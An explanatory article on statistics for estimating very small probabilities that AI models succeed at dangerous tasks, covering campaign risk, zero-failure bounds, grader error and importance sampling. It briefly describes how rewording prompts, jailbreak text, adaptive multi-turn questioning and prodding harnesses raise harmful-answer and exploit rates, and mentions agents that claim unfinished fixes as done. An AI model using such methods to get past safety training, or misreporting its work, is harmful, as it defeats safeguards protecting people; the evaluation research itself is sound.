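# Estimating very small probabilities that an AI model succeeds at a dangerous task

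## What is being estimated, and why rates near zero matter

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or turning a known software flaw into working attack code. AI developers and a few outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), run these tests before a model is released. The evaluator has the model attempt a task repeatedly and checks whether each attempt succeeds. The model usually gets only a few attempts, because long ones cost money. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for instance, a version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

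Ten attempts are enough to distinguish a model that succeeds half the time from one that almost never does, but not a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, because both will almost always produce ten failures. The difference matters when someone can make ten thousand independent attempts, since they would almost certainly succeed at least once at the higher rate but have only about a 1% chance at the lower one.

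The quantity being estimated is the per-attempt success rate p, the probability that one independent attempt at a task succeeds with a given model, prompt and set of tools. An attempt, or "rollout", is one complete run of the model on the task. Two attempts from the same starting point can differ because a language model samples each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each attempt succeeded.

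Anthropic encountered a small p of this kind early in 2026, when its staff asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to take some control of a machine. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. The exploits were crude and worked only in the test environment, but the company still called the result concerning. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reran the experiment on the newer Claude Mythos Preview and counted 181 working exploits (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). Benchmark scores have risen quickly elsewhere too, which is one reason to care about a rate while it is still close to zero.

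### A rate for a model in a given set-up

The rate p describes a model together with its prompt, tools, time limit and elicitation, which is the effort put into drawing out the model's best work. Changing any of these changes p, sometimes enormously.

The simplest example is a limit on how long a model can work. AISI and the security firm Irregular gave recent models much larger token budgets than usual on hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have estimated a success rate of zero on those tasks.

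A model's success also depends on the software around it. ExploitBench is a set of 41 tasks that ask for exploits against V8, a JavaScript engine. A model earns the top grade on a task if it can run any code it chooses on the target. Anthropic notes that no model except Mythos Preview reached that grade on any task in the standard set-up. One other model reached it on two tasks, but only with a proprietary scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and manages its memory).

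Sometimes a model can get much further on a task with little more than a prompt to continue. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, found that agents on ExploitBench mostly ended their own runs before using up their budget. Their harness prompted one open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, to continue, and changed "impossible" to "not yet achieved" in its running summaries. On the 21 tasks that Mythos Preview had fully solved, MiMo's coverage of the graded steps, pooled over three runs, rose from 32.4% to 67.0%.

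Those examples all concern ability on hazardous tasks, but the largest difference between set-ups comes from a harmless one. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar small games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game unaided and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built. On another game it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness, so better elicitation does not always help. But even a precise estimate of p holds only for the set-up that produced it. Someone else's scaffold may give a rate hundreds of times higher, and taking more samples from the original set-up would not reveal this.

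### From one attempt to a campaign

An attacker whose model rarely works can keep trying. A campaign is a series of many attempts at the same goal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, each fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is the product of n such factors, (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

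P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Take p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000. Then 0.9999^10,000 is about 0.37, and the campaign succeeds with probability 63%.

Ten thousand attempts that each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of success have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. They still produce one success on average, because some campaigns produce two or more, which balance the 37% that produce none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of queries, n, by the chance of a harmful answer to each, p. For a million daily queries with a one-in-a-million chance each, this gives one harmful answer a day. That is the correct average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is again 63%. The product np is a good approximation to this probability only when np is well below 1.

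| Per-attempt success rate | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |

A test of a hundred attempts will probably produce no successes for any row of this table. Real use can involve as many attempts as the right-hand column, or more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day.

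Deliberate campaigns are already affordable. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. AISI puts the average cost of its hacking attempts, each limited to 50 million tokens, at around $10, so ten thousand attempts would cost about $100,000. Money isn't the only constraint. An attempt that alerts the victim may be the last one, and somebody has to recognise a success, which is easy for a crashed server and hard for a chemical recipe that nobody has tried.

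The formula also holds only if every attempt has the same p and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. Fresh runs of an unchanged model on an unchanged task satisfy both conditions. An attacker who reads the failures and rewrites the prompt violates them, and is usually more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. Attempts at different targets don't share a single p either. Carlini and colleagues, for example, pointed each run at a different file to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. With separate rates, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk.

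### Two sources of chance

The risk from repeated attempts depends on how a model's success rate varies across tasks, as well as on its average. Suppose the average over a large collection of tasks is 1 in 10,000, and an attacker chooses one task at random and tries it 10,000 times. If the model has the same success rate on every task, the attacker succeeds with probability 63%. If the model always succeeds on one task in 10,000 and never on the others, the probability is 1 in 10,000, and repeated attempts do not increase it.

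Whether an attempt succeeds depends on which output the model samples if every task has the same success rate, and on which task is chosen if success is concentrated in a few tasks. An evaluator who tries each task once can't tell these situations apart, because in both, an attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000. Distinguishing them requires repeated attempts at the same task.

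Statisticians of ordinary benchmarks split the two with the law of total variance, as in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). For a pass-or-fail result, with pₓ the success rate on task x, it reads:

variance of one result = variance of pₓ across tasks + average of pₓ(1 − pₓ)

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise. Sampling each question many times averages out the prediction noise, but the evaluator can reduce the data noise only by adding questions.

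Research on rare events has tended to consider one source of randomness at a time. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, treats the model as deterministic and asks how often a random input causes a catastrophe, though he adds that one could count the model's own random draws as part of the input. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, fix the input and ask how often the sampled output is bad. Jones and colleagues consider both sources. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a single response to it shows a specified behaviour, and study how this probability varies across queries.

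A harmful answer that is rare in a single test can become much more likely when the model answers many times or the question is reworded. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to small, safety-trained open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. The researchers also had another model reword the questions, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Qwen2.5-7B's chance of giving a harmful answer at 2 in 10,000 with the original wording and 45% with the worst of 25 rewordings.

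### Unable, or able and usually refusing

Qwen's rate was only 2 in 10,000 because safety training had taught it to refuse. It had the ability, since rewording the prompt was enough to get the answer. Opus 4.6, by contrast, attempted to write Firefox exploits but was mostly unable to, and succeeded only twice. A small p can describe either case, but different changes will raise it. Rewording the prompt or retraining the model can end refusals, while larger budgets, better scaffolds and the next generation of models overcome inability.

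Some experiments distinguish refusal from inability. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents that act on physical equipment, no model refused any harmful task. GPT-6-Astra's attack success rate was 72% at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort, and the remaining attempts failed because the model did not carry the task through. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) separately measures how often a model completes a task faithfully or uses the permitted tool, which helps avoid mistaking incompetence for good behaviour. Agents that give up early, like those of Kang and colleagues, fit neither description well, because they didn't refuse and were capable of more than they had done when they stopped.

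Most published experiments on estimating rare language-model events concern refusal, or a stand-in such as how often an unlikely word appears in the output, because these are easier to test. A harmful answer is short, so researchers can sample thousands of answers and grade them automatically, while one attempt at a hacking task may run to millions of tokens. It is uncertain how far the results apply when a model lacks the skill for a task, because a small change can make a model stop refusing, but nobody knows of a comparably small change that gives it a missing skill.

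### Errors counted in factors of ten

An estimate of p can go wrong through bias, a tendency to come out too high or too low on average over many repetitions of the whole test, or through variance, the scatter from one repetition to the next. Naive sampling, which runs the unmodified model n times and divides the number of successes by n, has no bias at all. Its trouble is variance. Let p be 1 in 10,000 and n be 1,000. About 90% of such tests record no success and return an estimate of zero. About 9% record one success and return 1 in 1,000, ten times too high. The average over all tests is exactly right, and no single test comes anywhere near it. (A test without successes isn't worthless, since it still supports an upper confidence bound on p.)

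The naive estimate is precise only if its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)/n), is small relative to p. Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is about 1/√(np), or one over the square root of the expected number of successes. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 expected successes. That means a million attempts when p is 1 in 10,000 and, as Yang and colleagues calculate, about 10¹¹ when p is one in a billion.

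Most decisions don't require an estimate of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to be accurate to within 10%. In a campaign of 10,000 attempts, doubling p from 1 to 2 in 10,000 raises the chance of at least one success from 63% to 86%, while dividing it by 100 lowers that chance from 63% to 1%. Researchers therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude, using the logarithmic error |log₁₀(estimate/p)|. An estimate ten times too high or too low has an error of 1, and an estimate of zero has an infinite error.

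Yang and colleagues also object to the usual alternative, squared relative error, because it can penalize overestimates far more than underestimates. An underestimate can never score worse than 1, while an estimate ten times too high scores 81 and one a hundred times too high scores 9,801. A rule that always answers "zero" would therefore beat naive sampling in the example above, with a score of 1 against an average of about 10. Logarithmic error, however, penalizes confusing one in a billion with one in a hundred million as much as confusing 1% with 10%. Jones and colleagues report absolute error alongside it to catch mistakes in the larger probabilities.

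The direction of an error also matters. An overestimate wastes time and perhaps leads to needless safeguards, but further testing tends to correct it, whereas an underestimate gives people a reason to stop testing. Jones and colleagues warn that underestimates give developers "a false sense of security", and Yang and colleagues see it as an advantage of logarithmic error that it penalises underestimates more than overestimates of the same absolute size.

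Ordinary practice already tends to produce underestimates. Short tests of rare events mostly return zero, and nearly every way of saving resources in the set-up lowers p. AISI acknowledges that its token cap and simple scaffold artificially lower success rates. Hilton adds that a tiny probability can rise greatly when the inputs change, so a low estimate from the evaluator's own inputs may not hold for other people's. A lenient grader, however, inflates p, as does a test environment with weaker defences than a real target.

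## What a record of no successes can show

When a model fails every attempt at a dangerous task, naive sampling estimates its success rate as zero. The true rate may be above zero, but the failures do rule out high rates. For example, a model that succeeds half the time would almost never fail a hundred times in a row. An upper confidence bound gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after that many failures.

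### The bound after n failures

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The evaluator picks a small probability α, usually 5%, and finds the rate at which n failures would have exactly that chance:

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

Any success rate above the 95% upper bound would have produced n straight failures less than 5% of the time. "95% confidence" means that someone who calculated the bound this way for many tests would get a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of them. It does not mean that this model's rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the test.

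For large n the bound is close to −ln(α)/n. At α = 0.05, −ln(α) is 2.996, so statisticians use 3/n and call it the rule of three. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace it to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, an exact method that also handles records with some successes. For example, one success in n attempts raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, is useless here because the standard error is calculated as zero when there are no successes.

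| Failures, with no success | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of a success in a campaign of 10,000 attempts, if p equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3.0% |
| about 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1.0% |

The last column comes from putting the bound into the campaign formula, which gives a 1 − α^(B/n) chance of at least one success in a campaign of B attempts. If the test was as long as the campaign, this chance is 95%, so we can infer very little about the next ten thousand attempts from ten thousand failures. Lowering it to 5% requires a test 58 times as long as the campaign, or about 584,000 failures for a campaign of 10,000. Tuyl and colleagues warn against reading the 3 in the rule as a limit on the number of events in a future trial. If p is 3/n, another n attempts will produce four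 or more successes about 35% of the time.

AISI pays about $10 per hacking attempt, so testing one model on one task in one set-up with three million attempts would cost about $30 million.

### Measuring costs more than bounding

The relative error r of naive sampling is about 1/√(np), so measuring a rate p with relative error r takes n ≈ 1/(p r²) attempts. For p = 1/10,000 and r = 10%, this is the million attempts of the earlier example. Because r is only one standard deviation, getting within 10% of the true rate in 95% of tests takes nearly four million attempts. Bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 takes only 30,000 attempts, if all of them fail. But a model whose rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of failing all of them, so an evaluator who hopes for no successes needs a model much safer than the bound. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of no successes is 74%.

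Either way the cost is proportional to 1/p, which is the reason for methods such as importance sampling that make the rare event common.

Safety engineers faced the same problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flying hour for civil aircraft. This requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But by the rule of three, showing that an aircraft meets it by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

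Testers still need very long tests even if they fix faults as they find them. In data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that reaching a mean time to failure of 289 time units took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 units took 70 times that long. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Other evidence, such as the quality of the engineering, raises the level of reliability that testers can validate, but in their view not by enough.

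Their evidence concerns conventional software, and someone evaluating an AI model has the one advantage of being able to run thousands of attempts in parallel. But the same limit applies to what failed attempts alone can establish. Their warning that a reliability figure holds only for the environment in which the testing took place also applies.

### What the evaluator believed beforehand

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of *p*, and updates it on the failures. The usual prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. After *n* observed failures, the parameters become *a* and *b* + *n*.

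With a = b = 1, every value of p is equally likely at the start, and the 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), almost the same as the exact bound. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, has a = b = 1/2, which puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives a 95% limit of about 1.9/n. The table also includes a prior that someone who expects a rare event might hold, which gives equal probability to each factor of ten between 1 in 100 million and 1.

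| | 95% limit after 10 failures | After 100 | After 1,000 | Chance of a success in the next 1,000 attempts, after 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, no prior | 25.9% | 2.95% | 0.30% | none given |
| Uniform prior | 23.8% | 2.92% | 0.30% | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior | 17.1% | 1.90% | 0.19% | 29% |
| Even over factors of ten | 3.4% | 0.42% | 0.05% | 6% |

The three priors are applied to the same data, but the resulting estimates for the next thousand attempts differ by a factor of eight. More testing would not bring the uniform and Jeffreys estimates together, since after any long run of failures, the chance of a success in a second run of the same length is 50% under the uniform prior and 29% under the Jeffreys prior. A hundred failures also give little evidence about very small rates. Under the last prior, they lower the probability that p exceeds one in a million only from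 75% to 65%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that supposedly neutral priors aren't neutral when no events have been observed. A uniform prior, for example, puts a 50% chance on p being above 50%, which is implausible for a rare event. They prefer a prior based on what is already known. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, and the old one caused 15 per 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's reaction rate, while a prior built around the old agent's rate gives 0.11%.

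Using an older drug's record as the prior works when the new drug resembles it, but this method is much less reliable for AI models. Firefox exploits increased sharply between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so an evaluator who used the older model's record as the prior for the newer one would have been badly misled. It seems better to report the exact bound, which needs no prior, and to show alongside it how much the estimate changes under several different priors.

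### Failures that count for less than they seem

All of these limits assume that the n attempts are independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how that assumption can fail. Suppose a hidden factor, fixed for each campaign, makes every attempt in the campaign succeed or every attempt fail. If the factor favours success in 20% of campaigns, a single attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding. A campaign of 100 attempts will still record no successes 80% of the time, and the evaluator will then report an upper bound of 2.95%.

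In practice the shared factor may be a missing package or a badly formatted prompt. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes one such fault, found while testing agents built on Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model. The software labelled every tool result with the wrong role because of the name the server used for the model. The runs finished normally, and the solve counts were similar to those of the correct set-up. The fault probably mattered little in this case, since an experiment of 4,620 runs on this and three similar faults detected no change in the solve rate. But repeating the runs would never have exposed it, because every repeat had the same fault.

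The choice of tasks can have the same effect as a hidden factor. Suppose a model fails all 100 attempts at each of ten tasks drawn at random from a large collection. The thousand failures give an upper bound of 0.3% on its average success rate for those ten tasks. The upper bound for the whole collection is 25.9%, the same as if there had been only ten attempts, because the model might reliably solve a quarter of all tasks and the draw might have missed them.

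In Nguyen's records, success appears to be concentrated in this way, at least for a small model on harmless work. The agents ran on E4B, one of the smallest Gemma 4 models, and had to fix reported bugs in public Python projects. They attempted each of 263 tasks in 6 to 31 runs and never solved 59% of them. In one set of 128 tasks, the unmodified agent solved 10 in all eight of its runs, 83 in none, and the other 35 in only some.

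A task the agent has never solved may still have a substantial success rate. As Nguyen remarks, a task that the agent solves one time in ten will stay unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time (0.9⁸ = 0.43). The exact upper bound on the success rate is 31% after eight failures and 9% after 31. Two modified agents later made eight runs between them on each of the 83 tasks. They succeeded in 10 of the 664 runs, solving seven of the tasks at least once. Nguyen doesn't attribute these successes to the modifications, since a few would be expected from tasks with low but nonzero success rates.

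An evaluator who watches the results can stop early without making the bound less reliable, provided there has been no success so far. The bound comes out too low only if the record stays clean past the point where a clean record had less than a 5% chance, and that chance doesn't depend on when the evaluator stops. Restarting the count after a success does make the bound less reliable. Suppose the evaluator sees a success, blames the test environment, repairs it and starts counting again from zero. If each fresh start has a 5% chance of producing a misleading clean record, ten starts have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore require a separate calibration for any rule that can also certify a model after a success.

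Some intervals remain valid however the evaluator decides when to stop testing. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate at once with a chosen probability. It builds them from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives loose limits for rates near zero. After 100 attempts with no successes, the inequality gives an upper limit of 12%, even before any widening for repeated looks, compared with 2.95% for the exact bound. The guarantee also requires the outputs to be independent.

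### Bounds for new prompts and whole conversations

One way to avoid the problem of dependence between attempts is to treat each prompt as the unit of evidence. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) count the responses to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one, and call this number T. If responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, T averages 1/p. They aim to set a lower limit L for each new prompt so that T is at least L for 90% of prompts.

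The method starts by sampling 500 responses to each training prompt and fitting a model that predicts, from the prompt, how many samples it will take to get an unsafe response. These predictions may be wrong, so they are checked on a separate set of prompts. Sampling every one of these prompts until an unsafe response appears would exceed the sampling budget, so each is randomly either sampled up to its predicted limit (or a fixed cap) or skipped. A sampled prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times, to stand in for those skipped. The weighted share of prompts that produce an unsafe response earlier than predicted then determines how far to adjust the predictions.

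The draw may depend on the prompt, but it must be fixed before anyone sees a response. Sampling more responses to prompts whose early responses looked interesting would invalidate the calibration. Given this restriction, the guarantee holds under any dependence between successive responses to the same prompt. It also requires the prompts to be drawn independently from the population of prompts the model will later receive.

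Davidov and colleagues tried this on 99,442 sentence openings from a toxicity dataset, using about 30 million completions from the small model Llama 3.2 1B. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget, and larger budgets gave higher, more useful limits. For dangerous capabilities, the weakness is that the 90% is an average over prompts. One prompt in ten may fall short of its limit, and those prompts could be the ones that matter most. Davidov and colleagues point out that a developer cannot select the prompts with the highest limits and assume that 90% coverage holds among them.

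In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) treat each whole conversation as one sample. They start with 68 harmful requests about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, and have models write 100 milder questions related to each. A random process then picks five questions to ask in turn. In one version, each question is similar in meaning to the one before. In another, the process also reacts to the model, tending to move towards the harmful request after an answer and away from it after a refusal. Turns within a conversation can influence each other, because only the conversations need to be independent.

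For each request and each way of choosing questions, Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. This works well for models that often give harmful answers. With jailbreak text (wording meant to defeat safety training) added to some questions, DeepSeek-R1's median interval for cybercrime was 72% to 94%. Amazon's Nova Premier did best, with a median interval of 0% to 7.1% on the same test, exactly the interval for 50 conversations without a harmful answer. (The upper end is above the rule of three's 6% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.) Fifty conversations are enough to rank these models but not to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in a million.

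The interval also applies only to the method used to choose the questions. Claude Sonnet 4's median for cybercrime was 3% to 21% with randomly chosen questions and jailbreak text, and 20% to 47% when the questions were adapted in response to its refusals. A more inventive attacker could succeed more often than either method did.

Both experiments measure how often a model produces harmful text. Nguyen's experiment measures whether an agent can complete a harmless task. None of the three bounds an agent's success rate at a hazardous task.

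### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and the grader catches every success but also marks one in 1,000 failures as a success. A million attempts will contain about 10 real successes and 1,000 false ones, so about 99% of the flagged successes are false and the estimated success rate is about 100 times too high. Taking more samples makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

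Winkler and colleagues took up this problem after the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. Hers was the programme's first positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having it, while using their own best estimate, 1 in 14,000, gave 5.3%. The upper limit looked cautious but made the illness seem less likely than the best estimate did. In the same way, an evaluator who assumes the highest plausible false-positive rate for a grader will dismiss real successes.

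The remedy is to check the attempts that the grader flags. People can rerun or read about a thousand flagged attempts, even when a million would be too many. A second grader with the same error rate would leave about one false success beside the ten real ones if its errors were independent of the first grader's, but it would help little if the same trick could fool both.

The rule of three also limits what testing the grader beforehand can show. Nguyen gave the grading program empty patches for 481 tasks, and it correctly rejected them all. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the false-positive rate, about 600 times a true success rate of 1 in 100,000. Empty patches are also the easiest failures to recognise, whereas most of the agent's failures were wrong fixes that it submitted as finished.

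A record with no flagged successes contains no false positives, but the grader may have missed real successes. If the grader recognises a share s of real successes, the test bounds s × p rather than the success probability p, and the upper limit on p rises from 3/n to 3/(sn), where n is the number of attempts. For example, a grader that misses half of the real successes doubles the limit.

An evaluator can estimate s by giving the grader known successes. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) similarly puts a Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of known attacks that screening models miss. If the grader recognises all of a hundred known successes, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that s is at least 97%. But if the model has never succeeded, the examples must come from elsewhere, such as exploits written by people, and a grader that recognises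 those may still miss a success that works differently.

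## Searching for rare inputs: the Alignment Research Center's experiments

Importance sampling avoids the large number of samples that naive sampling needs. It draws from a proposal, a different distribution in which successes are common, and then weights each success to correct for the change. Angell and colleagues used an altered copy of the model as the proposal. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, instead altered the distribution of inputs.

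### Reweighting

Let P(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution and Q(x) its probability under the proposal. The rate p is the total probability of all the inputs that produce the event. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)], summing over the inputs that produce the event

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from Q, where each success counts as its importance weight, P(x)/Q(x), and each failure counts as zero. The evaluator therefore draws n inputs from Q, adds up the weights of the successes and divides by n. This estimate is unbiased as long as Q gives nonzero probability to every input that can produce the event.

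Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, and the proposal makes every successful input 5,000 times more likely, so that half of all draws succeed. Each success then has a weight of 1/5,000. A hundred draws give about 50 successes and an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of 10%. Naive sampling needs a million attempts for the same precision.

The ideal proposal would draw only successes, each in proportion to its original probability, so that Q(x) = P(x)/p. Every weight would then equal p, so one draw would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, but it is a useful target. Hilton, who works at ARC, says a good proposal raises the probability of all the successes evenly. He warns against concentrating on a tiny subset, because the few successes drawn from outside it then get enormous weights.

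### How a missed route goes unnoticed

Suppose an event can happen by two routes, such as two different flaws in the same program. One has a probability of 1 in 10 million and the other 9 in 10 million, so p is 1 in a million. The evaluator's search finds only the rarer route, so the evaluator builds a proposal that takes this route in half of its draws and uses the original distribution for the rest. A thousand draws give about 500 successes, each with a weight of 2 in 10 million. The estimate is 1 in 10 million, which is ten times too low, yet its apparent relative error is only 3%.

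The estimator is still unbiased, because draws from the original distribution can take the other route. But a thousand draws have only a 0.045% chance of including such a success, so almost everyone who runs the test will get the low figure. If one is included, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to 1 in 500, which is 2,000 times too high.

The results would give the evaluator no reason for suspicion, because successes are plentiful, their weights are all equal, and a second test with fresh draws gives a similar result. The evaluator would need about two million draws to see the other route once, more than with naive sampling. A better check is to search again with a different method. Any new kind of success would show that the estimate is too low, but finding none would not show that it is right.

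### A test with known answers

Researchers can measure such errors only on events that are rare but still feasible to count by brute force. Wu and Hilton (2024) set up a test of this kind in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which began this line of work on language models. They used three small transformers (the usual architecture for language models) with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary and outputs the token with the highest logit. This process is deterministic, so all the randomness is in the input.

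Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, and "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. They drew each token independently. The rare event was the model outputting one particular target token.

To estimate the true rates, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and gave each estimation method about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. Naive sampling with that budget would return zero for most targets. The reference rates are also noisy for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a rate of one in a billion rests on about four occurrences, which gives a relative error of about 48%.

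This evidence is about unusual but harmless outputs, not about whether an agent can complete a hazardous task. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a simple filter could block a single dangerous token, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world.

### Searching the inputs

Wu and Hilton's simpler search method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts the probabilities of tokens at each position separately. It starts from the original distribution and repeats these steps 256 times:

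1. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal.
2. Compute the gradient of the target token's logit with respect to the input. This gives every possible token at every position a score, which approximates how much putting it there would raise the logit.
3. Average the scores over the batch, and blend in those from earlier batches with less weight the older they are.
4. Form the next proposal by multiplying each token's original probability by exp(score/T) and rescaling so that the probabilities at each position sum to 1.

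The temperature T controls how far the proposal moves from the original distribution. At T = 1, a token with a score of 3 becomes about 20 times more likely relative to a token with a score of 0. Each batch gives an importance sampling estimate, and the final answer is the average of these estimates.

ITGIS can fail when tokens matter in combination. If a model outputs the target only when the last two tokens match, no token helps by itself, and independent draws rarely produce a match.

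Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead. Its proposal distribution is proportional to P(x) × exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit on input x. There are too many inputs to calculate this distribution in full, so the method samples from it with a random walk. Each step picks a random position, uses the gradient to choose a promising replacement token, and then either makes the change or leaves the input as it was. The Metropolis–Hastings rule sets the probability of making the change so that, in the long run, the walk visits inputs at the frequencies given by the proposal distribution.

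Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at once and discarded the first third of the steps because these still depended on the starting points. Counting the discarded steps, MHIS used about 98,000 samples, 50% more than the nominal budget. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a technique for finding jailbreak prompts. They argue that any method for finding bad prompts can be turned into a way of estimating their probability, if one can calculate the weights.

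### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the numbers the model computes internally on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. This method doesn't require any examples of the event.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simplest version. For each input, it subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit, which gives a negative number unless the target has the highest logit. It then assumes these differences follow a bell curve. If their average is five standard deviations below zero, the estimated chance of reaching zero is about 3 in 10 million. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a similar formula with fitted constants. A curve can fit most of the data well and still be badly wrong about the extremes, which Hilton recalls the team found when they modelled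 logits as Gaussian. The useful part of that attempt was splitting the logits into two parts, which led to their main method.

That method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works on the model's final activations, the 512 numbers from which the model computes all the logits. QLD records these for n random inputs and whitens them, which means transforming them into uncorrelated coordinates. It then finds the activation closest to the average, in these coordinates, among those that would make the model output the target. Finally, it splits each recorded activation into a part a, which lies along the direction of that point, and a remainder b.

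If a and b are independent, combining the a from one input with the b from another gives as good a sample as taking both from the same input. So n inputs give n² combinations, and 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion. QLD's estimate is the share of these combinations for which the target has the highest logit.

For example, suppose the event requires an extreme a and an extreme b, each of which occurs once in a thousand inputs. If they are independent, p is one in a million. A sample of ten thousand inputs has only a 1% chance of including one with both. But it will include about ten extreme a's and ten extreme b's. Pairing every a with every b gives 100 million pairs, of which about 100 succeed, so the estimate is one in a million, which is correct.

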